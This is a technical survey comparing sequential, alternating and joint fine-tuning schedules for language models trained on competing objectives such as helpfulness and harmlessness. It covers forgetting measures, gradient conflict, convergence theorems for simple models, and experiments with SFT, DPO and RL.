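# Alternating versus joint optimization when fine-tuning on competing objectives

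## Training schedules, competing objectives and how forgetting is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers usually use it to teach a model several behaviours. For example, a chat model should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, help a user fill in a tax form, and solve mathematics problems. Each of these is an objective with its own data and its own way of scoring answers. Developers can train on the objectives one after another, in repeated turns, or all together in one mixture. The choice of schedule matters because training on one objective can undo what the model learned from another.

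Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can seem like competing objectives. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures failures on each separately in 21 models and finds that the two failure rates are almost uncorrelated. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of benign ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. A model can therefore be cautious without refusing many harmless requests, but these results don't show whether a particular training run will produce such a model.

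### The parts of a fine-tuning run

A language model computes its answers from its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows. Moving the parameters a small distance against the gradient lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales that distance, so one update is

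θ_new = θ − η g

where θ stands for the parameters and g for the gradient.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Its loss adds up, over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the example,

SFT loss = − Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the probability the model assigns. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11.

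Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a reference model, a frozen copy from which training discourages it from moving far:

DPO loss = − log σ( β (r⁺ − r⁻) ), with r = log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer)

The term r⁺ is for the preferred answer and r⁻ is for the rejected one, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a lower β lets the model drift further from its reference. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both r terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

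In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a simple rule or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of scoring. A maths answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the correct result and 0 otherwise, while a separate reward model graded open-ended chat.

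Many of the experiments save memory with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how complex a change they can make. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained about 84 million adapter parameters at rank 32, roughly 1% of the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Schedules as a scale of block lengths

The schedules differ in block length, the number of consecutive updates that one objective receives before training switches to another. If two objectives evenly split a budget of 2,000 updates, each receives 1,000 regardless of block length.

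| Schedule | Block length | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1,000 | 1 |
| Alternating, long blocks | 100 | 19 |
| Alternating, single updates | 1 | 1,999 |
| Joint | every update serves both | none |

Sequential training finishes one objective before starting the next and never returns to it. Alternating training switches between objectives repeatedly, and it is cyclic if the order is fixed and repeats. In joint training, all objectives contribute to every update, through a weighted sum of losses or a mixed batch. Alternating training is nearly equivalent to joint training when the learning rate is small and the objective changes after only one or a few updates. One update on objective A barely changes the gradient of objective B, so taking a step on each ends close to where a single step on the sum of the losses would.

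Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared all three schedules in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. Their alternating method, ALRIGHT, picks SFT or DPO at random before each update, with a set probability for each. When the two are equally likely, runs of the same objective last two updates on average. A variant, MAXRIGHT, picks the objective whose loss is further from its best attainable value, and repeats this comparison at set intervals. The model stayed near the intended balance when the comparison was made at every update, but swung between the objectives when it was made every 1,000 updates.

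Papers use different names for these schedules. Fernando and colleagues describe their alternating methods as joint training, Cai and colleagues write "mixed" for batches that contain several domains, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses "interleaved" for a run that alternates batches from two objectives. Replay, which mixes earlier examples into a later stage, can also make the later stage of a sequential run partly joint. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Forgetting in Language Models* by adding a replay term to the new task's loss.

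The alternating schedules compared here train the same parameters throughout but switch objectives, so each block of training can overwrite what the previous one learned. In an older sense of the term, alternating optimization splits the parameters into groups and improves one group at a time, holding the others fixed, for a single objective. *SliceFine* (2025) similarly changes which slice of the network it trains every 50 to 2,000 steps.

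How much the schedule matters depends on the training method. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), a model was trained for 10,000 steps on one physics task and then 10,000 on another. Under SFT it quickly forgot the first task, although SFT on both tasks together gave reasonable results on each. A model trained with RL retained both tasks even when they were trained in long blocks. This result covers only one pair of narrow tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about schedules under SFT also hold under RL.

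### Three ways objectives compete

Sometimes no model can fully meet every objective. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, a rater who judges only helpfulness prefers an answer that gives it, while a rater who judges only harm prefers a refusal. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines conflict as opposite labels on the same pair of answers. Such labels do not prove a true trade-off, since a third answer might satisfy both raters. When the trade-off is real, no training schedule can remove it, and the best a developer can do is choose a point on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Vu and colleagues also found that discarding every conflicting pair can lose useful training signal.

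In other cases, a model that does well on both objectives exists, but training fails to find it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train agents on simulated tasks where a careless action could do damage. The training data included outputs from models that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, typically by gathering information with tools and then offering the user clear options before acting. Plaut trained for safety first, helpfulness first and both at once, but none of these schedules found that strategy. The results all fell along one line, with safer models being less helpful. Plaut used plain DPO with adapters, so the failure may be specific to that method, but it shows that a downward-sloping line of results is poor evidence of a true trade-off.

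Finally, two objectives may be compatible and still compete for parameters and training data. For example, a model can both solve equations and refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Bhandari and colleagues checked a well-known human preference dataset and found no pair with opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and less than 1% overlap between the two objectives' prompts. Training on either objective still made the model worse at the other.

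Model size can determine how severely objectives compete. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that it could not reach low loss on English and Spanish at the same time. A model with spare capacity learned Spanish without getting worse at English, provided it was penalized for changing its predictions on earlier text. A saturated model therefore faces a trade-off that a larger one avoids. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows more generally that the total useful information shared features can supply across all tasks is at most the features' capacity plus the overlap between the tasks. Adapters for unrelated objectives therefore need a higher rank or separate parameters.

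### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting, which *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, is

forgetting = score after the objective's own stage − final score

Bhandari and colleagues first trained a model for helpfulness. Relative to the original model, it then favoured the more helpful answer in 66.1% of test pairs. After a second stage of training for harmlessness, this fell to 55.4%, so forgetting was 10.7 points. Forgetting can also be negative, as when they trained for instruction following and then honesty, and the instruction-following score rose from 85.1% to 87.8%, giving a value of −2.7 points.

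Some researchers subtract the final score from the best earlier score instead, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) does. If a task's score is 60 after its own training stage, rises to 66 during the next stage and ends at 58, forgetting is 2 points by the first formula and 8 by the second. Neither formula shows how the score changed between stages. In *ACLArena* (2026), a model scored 45.2 on a search benchmark after search training, 14.6 after a stage on e-commerce tasks, and 33.5 after a last stage on instruction following. Final forgetting was 11.7 points, but it had been 30.6 points after the e-commerce stage.

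*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that a low forgetting figure can also mean the model learned little to begin with, so forgetting needs to be reported alongside final scores. Measured forgetting also depends on which score is used. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the helpful answer fell by 9.9 points during harmlessness training, while the average strength of its preference for helpful answers nearly doubled. This is possible because a few large gains can raise the average even when many pairs get worse.

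Plaut's measure of persistence adds a comparison with a model that never had the earlier training. For safety followed by helpfulness it is

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

With invented scores of 2.2 after both stages, 1.0 after helpfulness only and 2.5 after safety only, persistence is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 80%.

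Forgetting and persistence, as written, do not apply to joint training because it has no separate stages. Comparing it with the other schedules requires the final scores on all objectives, ideally alongside those of models trained on each objective alone. Unlike a forgetting score, that comparison also shows what Cai and colleagues call rigidity, where an early stage limits how much the model gains from a later one.

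### Weighted losses and conflicting gradients

For two objectives, joint training commonly minimizes

L = λ L_A + (1 − λ) L_B

If L_A is 2.0, L_B is 0.5 and λ is 0.25, the combined loss is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. Changing the weight can affect a model's responses to some prompts much more than others. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for an explicit scene. At 0.5, it still refused but offered to write a romantic scene. The two settings gave much the same answer to a harmless request for advice.

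Whether an update for one objective hurts the other depends, for small steps, on the angle between their gradients:

cosine = (g_A · g_B) ÷ (|g_A| |g_B|)

The cosine similarity between two gradients runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to +1 (the same direction). In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative.

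Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss gradients on objectives A and B are g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.5, 1), which gives a cosine of about −0.45. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on B alone lowers B's loss by about 0.125 and raises A's by 0.05. A joint update with equal weights uses the average gradient (0.25, 0.5), and lowers A's loss by 0.025 and B's by 0.0375. *Sim+Real* (2026), a study of physical systems, derives the same pattern in general form. The second stage of sequential training contains no term that lowers the first loss, while joint training keeps such a term but makes slower progress on the second loss.

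Joint training can still raise A's loss. If g_B were three times as long, the average gradient would be (−0.25, 1.5) and the joint update would raise A's loss by 0.025. Yu and colleagues hold that conflict between gradients is not harmful on its own. They expect damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. They propose gradient surgery, which removes the opposing part of a gradient before the update.

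### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of schedules should give each one the same compute and the same data. Cai and colleagues did this for sequential and joint RL, using two passes over each domain's data and the same batch size and total number of updates. Schedules with the same number of updates can still use different amounts of compute. In Fernando and colleagues' experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, computing the SFT and DPO losses together increased running time by more than 50% over sequential training.

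The learning rate is harder to hold equal because it normally changes during a run, commonly with a short rise followed by a long decay. A joint run goes through this schedule once, whereas a sequential pipeline often restarts it at each stage, so training on the second objective begins with large updates just as the first drops out of the data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports continued pretraining experiments that fixed the total compute and the number of mathematics tokens but varied when those tokens appeared. With a learning rate that decayed throughout, mixing the mathematics in early gave a lower final mathematics loss than saving it all for the end, since late examples have little effect if the updates have already shrunk. With a constant rate, saving the mathematics for the end gave the lower loss.

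It is fairer to tune each schedule with the same effort and by the same criterion, one that counts both old and new objectives, than to use one learning rate for every schedule. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a model on tool use with two SFT settings. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In a two-stage run, using gentler settings in the second stage alone prevented most of the forgetting. A sequential run tuned only for its newest task will therefore make joint training look better than it is.

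The reference model needs the same care. Plaut trained for safety and then helpfulness, using the safety-trained model as the reference for the second stage, so the DPO loss discouraged the model from losing its safe behaviour. A joint run that starts from the original model has no safety-trained reference. Cai and colleagues also reset the reference between sequential stages and kept it fixed in joint training, but the difference may matter less there because their published RL objective has no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference. Bhandari and colleagues also let the reference change during training, but they scored every stage against the original model, which keeps the scores on the same scale.

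## What mathematical analysis predicts for each schedule

Exact analysis of training schedules is possible only for simple models, such as one with a single parameter, a linear regression, or a language model in which only the last layer learns. In these settings, training in repeated blocks moves the model towards parameters that satisfy every objective at once, if they exist, although sometimes very slowly. If no such parameters exist, a model trained in long blocks swings between the objectives for as long as the learning rate stays fixed.

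### When no model satisfies both objectives

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and the two losses are

L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ + 1)²

L_A is lowest at θ = 1 and L_B at θ = −1. The average of the two losses, ½ + ½θ², is lowest at θ = 0, where each loss is 0.5.

The gradient of that average is θ, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each joint update multiplies θ by 0.9. A joint run therefore settles at 0 wherever it starts. A long sequential run on A and then B ends at −1, where L_A is 2 and L_B is 0. The average loss there is 1, which is 0.5 above its minimum.

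The result of an alternating run depends on its block length k. Each update on A leaves 90% of the distance between θ and 1, so a block of k updates leaves 0.9^k of it. A block on B does the same to the distance between θ and −1. The run eventually settles into a cycle in which every A block ends at some value s and every B block ends at −s. An A block then starts at a distance of 1 + s from its target and ends at a distance of 1 − s:

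1 − s = 0.9^k (1 + s), so s = (1 − 0.9^k) ÷ (1 + 0.9^k)

At the end of a block, the average loss exceeds the best possible value by s²/2.

| Block length k | Swing s | Excess average loss | L_A and L_B after a block on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.117 | 0.13 and 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.00 and 2.00 |

With blocks of 100 updates, training on one objective completely undoes the training on the other, so repeating the cycle gains nothing over a single sequential pass. Switching objectives after every update gives almost the same result as joint training. For block lengths in between, the result depends on when the run stops. When k is 10, θ passes through 0 about four updates into each block, so a checkpoint saved then would be close to the joint solution. A checkpoint saved at the end of a block favours the objective trained last.

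### Why a shrinking learning rate closes the cycle

For a general learning rate η, the same formula holds with 1 − η in place of 0.9. When kη is small, the swing is about kη/2, so blocks of 10 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 and blocks of 100 updates at 0.001 both give a swing of about 0.05. For a fixed block length, both ends of the cycle approach θ = 0 as the learning rate approaches zero.

However, if the learning rate shrinks too quickly, the model stops before reaching the solution. For example, if a run starts at θ = 5, switches objectives after every update, and halves the learning rate after every pair of updates, θ never falls below about 3.3. A learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the cycle number, avoids this because the sum of the learning rates grows without limit.

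Liu and Vicente (2022), in *Convergence rates of the stochastic alternating algorithm for bi-objective optimization*, proved a general version of this result. Their algorithm takes n_a steps on one objective, then n_b steps on the other, and repeats the cycle with a learning rate that falls as 1/t. It approaches the minimum of a weighted sum in which the first objective has weight

λ = n_a ÷ (n_a + n_b)

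The share of updates therefore plays the same role as the loss weight in joint training. In the one-parameter example, three updates on A for every update on B lead to θ = 0.5 as the learning rate shrinks. At a fixed rate of 0.1, the same schedule swings between 0.42 and 0.58. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where a run could get stuck), a developer can trace the whole Pareto front by varying n_a and n_b.

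The proof works because the parameters move very little within one cycle when the learning rate is small. Each gradient stays close to its value at the start of the cycle, so the cycle approximates one step on the weighted sum. The error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, faster than the step itself. After T cycles, the gap from the best weighted loss is at most a constant times 1/T if both losses curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and a constant times 1/√T if they are only convex. This guarantee applies to the best point in the run, which may not be the last.

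### When a shared solution exists

Suppose the model has two parameters. Objective A has zero loss everywhere on one line, and objective B has zero loss everywhere on another. The lines cross at an angle φ, and both losses are zero at the point where they cross.

In linear regression, training on A until its loss is zero moves the parameters to the nearest point on A's line, and training on B then moves them to the nearest point on B's line. Once the parameters are on one of the lines, each move multiplies their distance from the crossing by cos φ, so a full cycle multiplies it by cos²φ. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) showed that learning is a sequence of these projections for linear models of any size, as long as one model fits every task perfectly.

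The table shows results for a model that starts on A's line, one unit from where it crosses B's line, and trains on A and B in turn. The error on an objective is the model's distance from that objective's line, and forgetting here is the squared error at the end of a cycle, averaged over the two objectives.

| Angle φ | Distance left after each cycle | Forgetting after 1 cycle | Forgetting after 10 cycles |
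|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 45° | 50% | 0.125 | below 0.000001 |
| 60° | 25% | 0.094 | below 0.000001 |
| 90° | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At 60°, four cycles reduce the model's distance from the shared solution to less than 1% of its original value. At 10°, this takes about 150 cycles, but the model forgets little in the meantime because the two lines are so close together that a point on one nearly fits the other.

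The effect of similarity between tasks therefore changes with repetition. After a single pass, tasks at intermediate angles cause the most forgetting, and there is none if the lines coincide or meet at a right angle. After many cycles, the most forgetting remains between the most similar tasks. Evron and colleagues proved that for two tasks in a repeated cycle, forgetting after k blocks is at most about 1/(2e(k − 1)), where e is about 2.718. After ten cycles, or 20 blocks, this limit is about 0.0097, regardless of the angle or the number of parameters in the model.

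Long blocks are thus much less harmful here than in the one-parameter example, where training fully on one objective in each block left the model no closer to the compromise. In this case, the same schedule converges even if the learning rate is never reduced.

### The order of many tasks

With more than two tasks, their order also matters. Suppose ten tasks each have a line of solutions through the same point, with each line turned 10° from the previous one, so the last is at right angles to the first. A model starts on the first line, one unit from the crossing, and trains on the tasks in order. Each new task reduces its distance from the crossing by only 1.5%, so it ends 0.87 units away, with a squared error of 0.76 on the first task. Training on the first task and then directly on the last would have put the model at the crossing, with no forgetting.

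Evron and colleagues used this effect to build task sequences that a model forgets almost entirely. Consecutive tasks are similar, so the model never gets much closer to the shared solution. Most of the tasks also lie close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last. As the number of tasks k grows, forgetting approaches its maximum of 1, falling short by at most a constant times 1/√k.

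Repeating the tasks prevents this outcome. When training cycles through T tasks in a fixed order, the worst-case forgetting after k blocks lies between T²/(24ek) and T²/√k, provided training has completed more than T cycles. Both bounds fall towards zero as k grows, but they rise with the square of the number of tasks. Drawing each task at random removes the dependence on T. Random order also led to less forgetting in practice on 128 tasks that Evron and colleagues designed to be hard for cyclic training.

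The 2022 bound for random order grew with the number of parameters, which made it useless for very large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They proved that training a task to convergence is equivalent to a single gradient step, with step size 1, on a modified loss that measures the squared distance to the task's solutions. The mathematics of ordinary gradient descent therefore applies to long blocks. The expected loss after k blocks is at most a constant times 1/k^(1/4). A similar bound holds when every task appears only once, so random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence even if no task repeats.

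*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) shows that smaller steps do better. Limiting the number of updates in each block, or adding a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters, shrinks the large step. If the limit tightens steadily during the run, the expected loss falls as 1/k. In a run of 100 blocks with equal learning rates, the last block would get about 2% as many updates as the first. No method can improve on the 1/k rate in the worst case, because a random order may not yet have reached some of the tasks. The one-parameter example leads to the same advice, since shortening the blocks and lowering the learning rate both reduce how far the model moves before training switches.

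The constants in these bounds matter as much as the rates. In the units of the table below, the loss before training is at most 0.5, so a bound is uninformative until it drops below 0.5.

| Random order | Bound on expected loss after k blocks | Blocks before the bound drops below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence, tasks can repeat | 2 ÷ k^(1/4) | more than 256 |
| Trained to convergence, no repeats | 7 ÷ (k − 1)^(1/4) | more than 38,000 |
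| Blocks that shorten during the run | 20 ÷ (k + 1) | more than 39 |

The first two bounds have alternatives that fall faster but depend on the size of the model or the data. For a developer with two or three objectives and a few cycles, the exact two-task results are more informative than any bound in this table. It is unknown whether the 1/k rate requires shorter blocks or is only easier to prove with them.

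A developer who knows how the tasks relate to one another may be able to do better than random order. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) tests orders that place dissimilar tasks next to each other. These orders converged faster than random ones on artificial regression tasks and on image classification. But the paper also constructs sets of tasks for which the loss after a single pass in such an order does not approach zero, however many tasks there are. A hybrid of the two orders avoids that failure and keeps the guarantee for random order.

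### Theorems on preference training and supervised fine-tuning

Fernando and colleagues proved two theorems about language models trained with both DPO and SFT. Both concern the gap between a run's weighted loss, λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss, and the lowest value any parameters can reach.

According to the first theorem, there are datasets for which DPO followed by SFT, with T updates each, never closes this gap. It stays above a fixed constant for every sufficiently large T. The proof uses one parameter θ, one preference pair and one SFT example, with these losses:

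DPO loss = log(1 + e^(5 + θ/2)) and SFT loss = log(1 + e^(−θ/2))

DPO always lowers θ and SFT always raises it. With equal weights, the best compromise is θ = −5, where each loss is about 2.58. A long DPO stage that starts at 0 takes θ far below −10. SFT then starts where its loss is steepest, and the same number of updates brings θ back past 0. For any θ above 0, the average loss is more than 0.25 above its minimum. Longer stages don't help, because they only move θ further in each direction.

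The second theorem covers ALRIGHT, which alternates at random and chooses DPO with probability λ. On average, its update equals the joint update on the weighted loss, so the random choice only adds noise. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the expected gap after T updates is at most a constant times log T/√T. The factor log T/√T is 0.46 for 100 updates, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million.

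Both theorems assume that the model's probabilities have the softmax form

π(y | x) = exp(θ · φ(y, x)) ÷ Σ exp(θ · φ(y′, x))

where φ(y, x) is a fixed list of numbers that describes prompt x and answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. This is accurate if training changes only the last layer of the network. Both losses are then convex, and their gradients cannot exceed a fixed size, which is what the proof for random alternation needs. When training changes the deeper layers, φ changes too and the proof no longer applies. For that case, Fernando and colleagues rely on experiments.

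The guarantee for alternation holds for every dataset that fits the assumptions, while the failure of sequential training is proved only for at least one. If the SFT data in the example above had contained the other answer, SFT would also have lowered θ, and DPO followed by SFT would have approached the best value of both losses. The theorems therefore show that sequential training can fail where random alternation cannot, but a developer still has to find out whether their own data would cause that failure. The theorems don't establish whether alternation is better than joint training, and the first covers only DPO followed by SFT, not the reverse order.

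### Proofs on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that SFT and RL always interfere, whichever comes first. Their first theorem supposes that SFT has matched its data perfectly. RL then maximizes a reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The best possible result of that second stage has a known form:

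π_RL(answer) = π_SFT(answer) × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. From this, Niu and colleagues show that the SFT loss cannot fall during RL. It stays the same only if all the answers in the SFT data to a given prompt earn the same reward.

For example, suppose the SFT data contain two answers to a prompt equally often, and the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. After SFT, the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, RL raises the probability of the first answer to 73%, and the SFT loss rises to 0.81. With β = 0.1, the model almost never gives the second answer, and the loss rises to 5.0.

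This result is weaker than it may sound, because once a model has reached the lowest possible SFT loss, further training can only leave that loss unchanged or raise it. The increase doesn't necessarily mean lower quality, since in the example the model has learned to prefer the better answer. The penalty in the second stage also keeps the model near its SFT behaviour, and β sets how strongly.

For the reverse order, Niu and colleagues prove that SFT lowers the reward that RL achieved. They assume that the RL model is at a peak of the reward, so any nearby change lowers it, and that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. The first assumption is doubtful in their own setting, because RL with a penalty stops short of the highest reward.

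A side result that may be more useful in practice limits how much the second stage can change the first stage's expected reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the change is at most √(2B), where B is the average KL divergence between the models after and before the second stage, a standard measure of how much their answer probabilities differ. When B is 0.02, the expected reward can change by at most 0.2. A second stage that barely changes the model's answer probabilities therefore cannot lower that reward by much, which fits Joshi, Srebro and Malach's results with gentler second-stage settings.

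Niu and colleagues tested both orders by training Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss jumped and eventually exceeded that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, accuracy ended at 67.2%, below the original model's 69.5%. But both stages trained the same task, and SFT on its correct labels should not leave a model worse than it started. The drop may be due more to that particular SFT run than to a conflict between the two methods.

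They conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as one joint problem, but neither theorem analyses joint training. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compares RL alone, SFT followed by RL, and a joint run that added the two losses with a fixed weight. The joint run had the lowest reward of the three, which shows that a fixed sum can worsen results on the objective a developer cares about most. The comparison measured only reward, so it doesn't show how well each model kept what it had learned from SFT.

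### What the models leave out

The biggest omission in these analyses is that training changes a real network's features. In linear regression and the softmax model, training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features. In a real network, a long block on one objective can also alter the features available to the other. The linear theory carries over to extremely wide networks whose features barely change during training, but it is unclear how closely fine-tuning resembles that case.

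Real losses are not convex either, so training may fail to find a good solution that exists, as happened under every schedule in Plaut's experiments. If the losses had been convex, joint training would have found it.

Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, so the first updates after a switch still push partly towards the previous objective. In some joint runs, a program adjusts the loss weights during training, and those weights can oscillate on their own. None of the models above includes either effect.

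The theorems on regression and on DPO concern loss on fixed training data, but a developer usually wants to know how the model handles new prompts. A small rise in training loss can accompany a large change in behaviour or none. A block of training on another objective also changes which answers the model produces, and so changes the data for the next block of RL. Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that RL always reaches its best possible result, but a real run can only reinforce answers that the model still produces.

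## Experiments on instruction and preference data

Real networks violate the theorems' assumptions, so researchers have to measure the effects of each schedule. Experiments with example answers and preference pairs mostly favour mixing or rapid alternation over long separate stages. But the damage from separate stages ranges from none to almost total, and much of it depends on what the model learns about the earlier objective from the later data.

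### Alternating between SFT and DPO

Fernando and colleagues first posted their comparison of the three schedules in October 2024. They trained adapters on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B, using GPT-4's answers to everyday instructions for SFT and human preferences about chat answers for DPO.

Before each update, ALRIGHT chooses DPO at random with probability λ, and SFT otherwise. MAXRIGHT compares the losses instead:

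1. Draw a batch for each objective and compute both losses.
2. From each loss, subtract the lowest value reached by a separate run on that objective alone.
3. Multiply the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
4. Take one gradient step on the objective with the larger weighted gap.

If the DPO loss is 0.3 above its best value and the SFT loss is 0.2 above its own, then at λ = 0.5 the weighted gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so MAXRIGHT's next update uses the DPO loss. At λ = 0.25, the gaps are 0.075 and 0.15, so the update uses the SFT loss. λ therefore sets how close each loss should get to its best value, whereas in ALRIGHT it sets each objective's share of the updates. At λ = 0.75, for instance, MAXRIGHT's target DPO gap is one third the size of the SFT gap.

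Computing both losses at every update is slow, so a faster version of MAXRIGHT computes both only every k updates. In between, it refreshes only the stored gap of the objective it is training. If SFT updates raise the DPO loss, the stored DPO gap stays the same and the switch back to DPO comes too late. This is why the model swung so widely between the objectives when k was 1,000. The main experiments used k = 10.

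The Llama-3-8B runs lasted four passes through the data. The sequential runs used SFT for the first one, two or three passes and DPO for the rest, which is the usual order for chat models. The other schedules used matching values of λ. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the preference dataset. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, measured general knowledge.

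| Schedule | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Joint (weighted sum) | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4–74.2% |

The sequential models won far less often than the others. On MMLU, the schedules differed by at most 3.2 points at any one value of λ, and none was consistently best. Alternation had no clear advantage over a weighted sum in these results, except that it used fewer computational resources.

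The gap in win rates is more likely due to the DPO stage making the model lose the detailed style of GPT-4's instruction answers than to the model forgetting its preference training. Forgetting is probably not the cause because the sequential run had only just finished DPO, and when Pythia-1B went through the stages in the same order, sequential training came closer to the best DPO loss than alternation did. In a sample answer about what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model wrote a few fragments, including "Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained and alternating models listed the equipment in full. A GPT-4 judge may well favour long answers that resemble its own, so the win rates could overstate the difference in quality.

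Pythia-1B was also trained with the stages in reverse order, the order covered by the theorem on sequential training. The final models were still biased towards SFT, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. ALRIGHT produced a similar range of compromises to the weighted sum, and MAXRIGHT came closest to the best values of both losses.

On Llama-3-8B, the weighted sum took up to 58% longer than sequential training because each update processed both kinds of data. Alternation took little or no extra time. These timings somewhat favour the joint and alternating runs, which could stop early once they reached a reference Pareto front, whereas the sequential runs could not. MAXRIGHT also needs separate runs to find the best value of each loss, but a developer can reuse those values for every λ.

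### Training on one preference after another

Bhandari and colleagues used DPO for both stages and trained on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. They measured accuracy by comparing each trained model with the original, so 50% means no overall change. They scored both objectives after every stage, so their results also show how training on the second objective alone affects performance on the first. These results are enough to calculate persistence with Plaut's formula.

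| Dataset | Training order | First objective after its own stage | After both stages | After the second objective only | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% | 62% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% | 78% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% | 85% |
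| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% | 38% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% | 101% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honest | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% | not meaningful |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% | not meaningful |

Persistence has no useful meaning for UltraFeedback, because training on either objective alone taught the other at least as well as direct training did.

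In the other three datasets, the objective with the stronger signal persisted better through later training on the other objective. Signal strength here is the margin, which is β times the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers. On HH-RLHF, the margin was 0.93 for harmlessness and 0.73 for helpfulness after each objective's own training stage. Later harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 69%, while later helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by only 24%.

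On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin was 14.1 after harmlessness training and rose to 16.9 during helpfulness training. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which makes the preference easy to learn. Its preferred helpful answers are also mostly harmless, so helpfulness training continued to reinforce harmlessness. Because helpfulness training weakened harmlessness with the other dataset but strengthened it with this one, a developer cannot infer from the names of two objectives how much one will damage the other.

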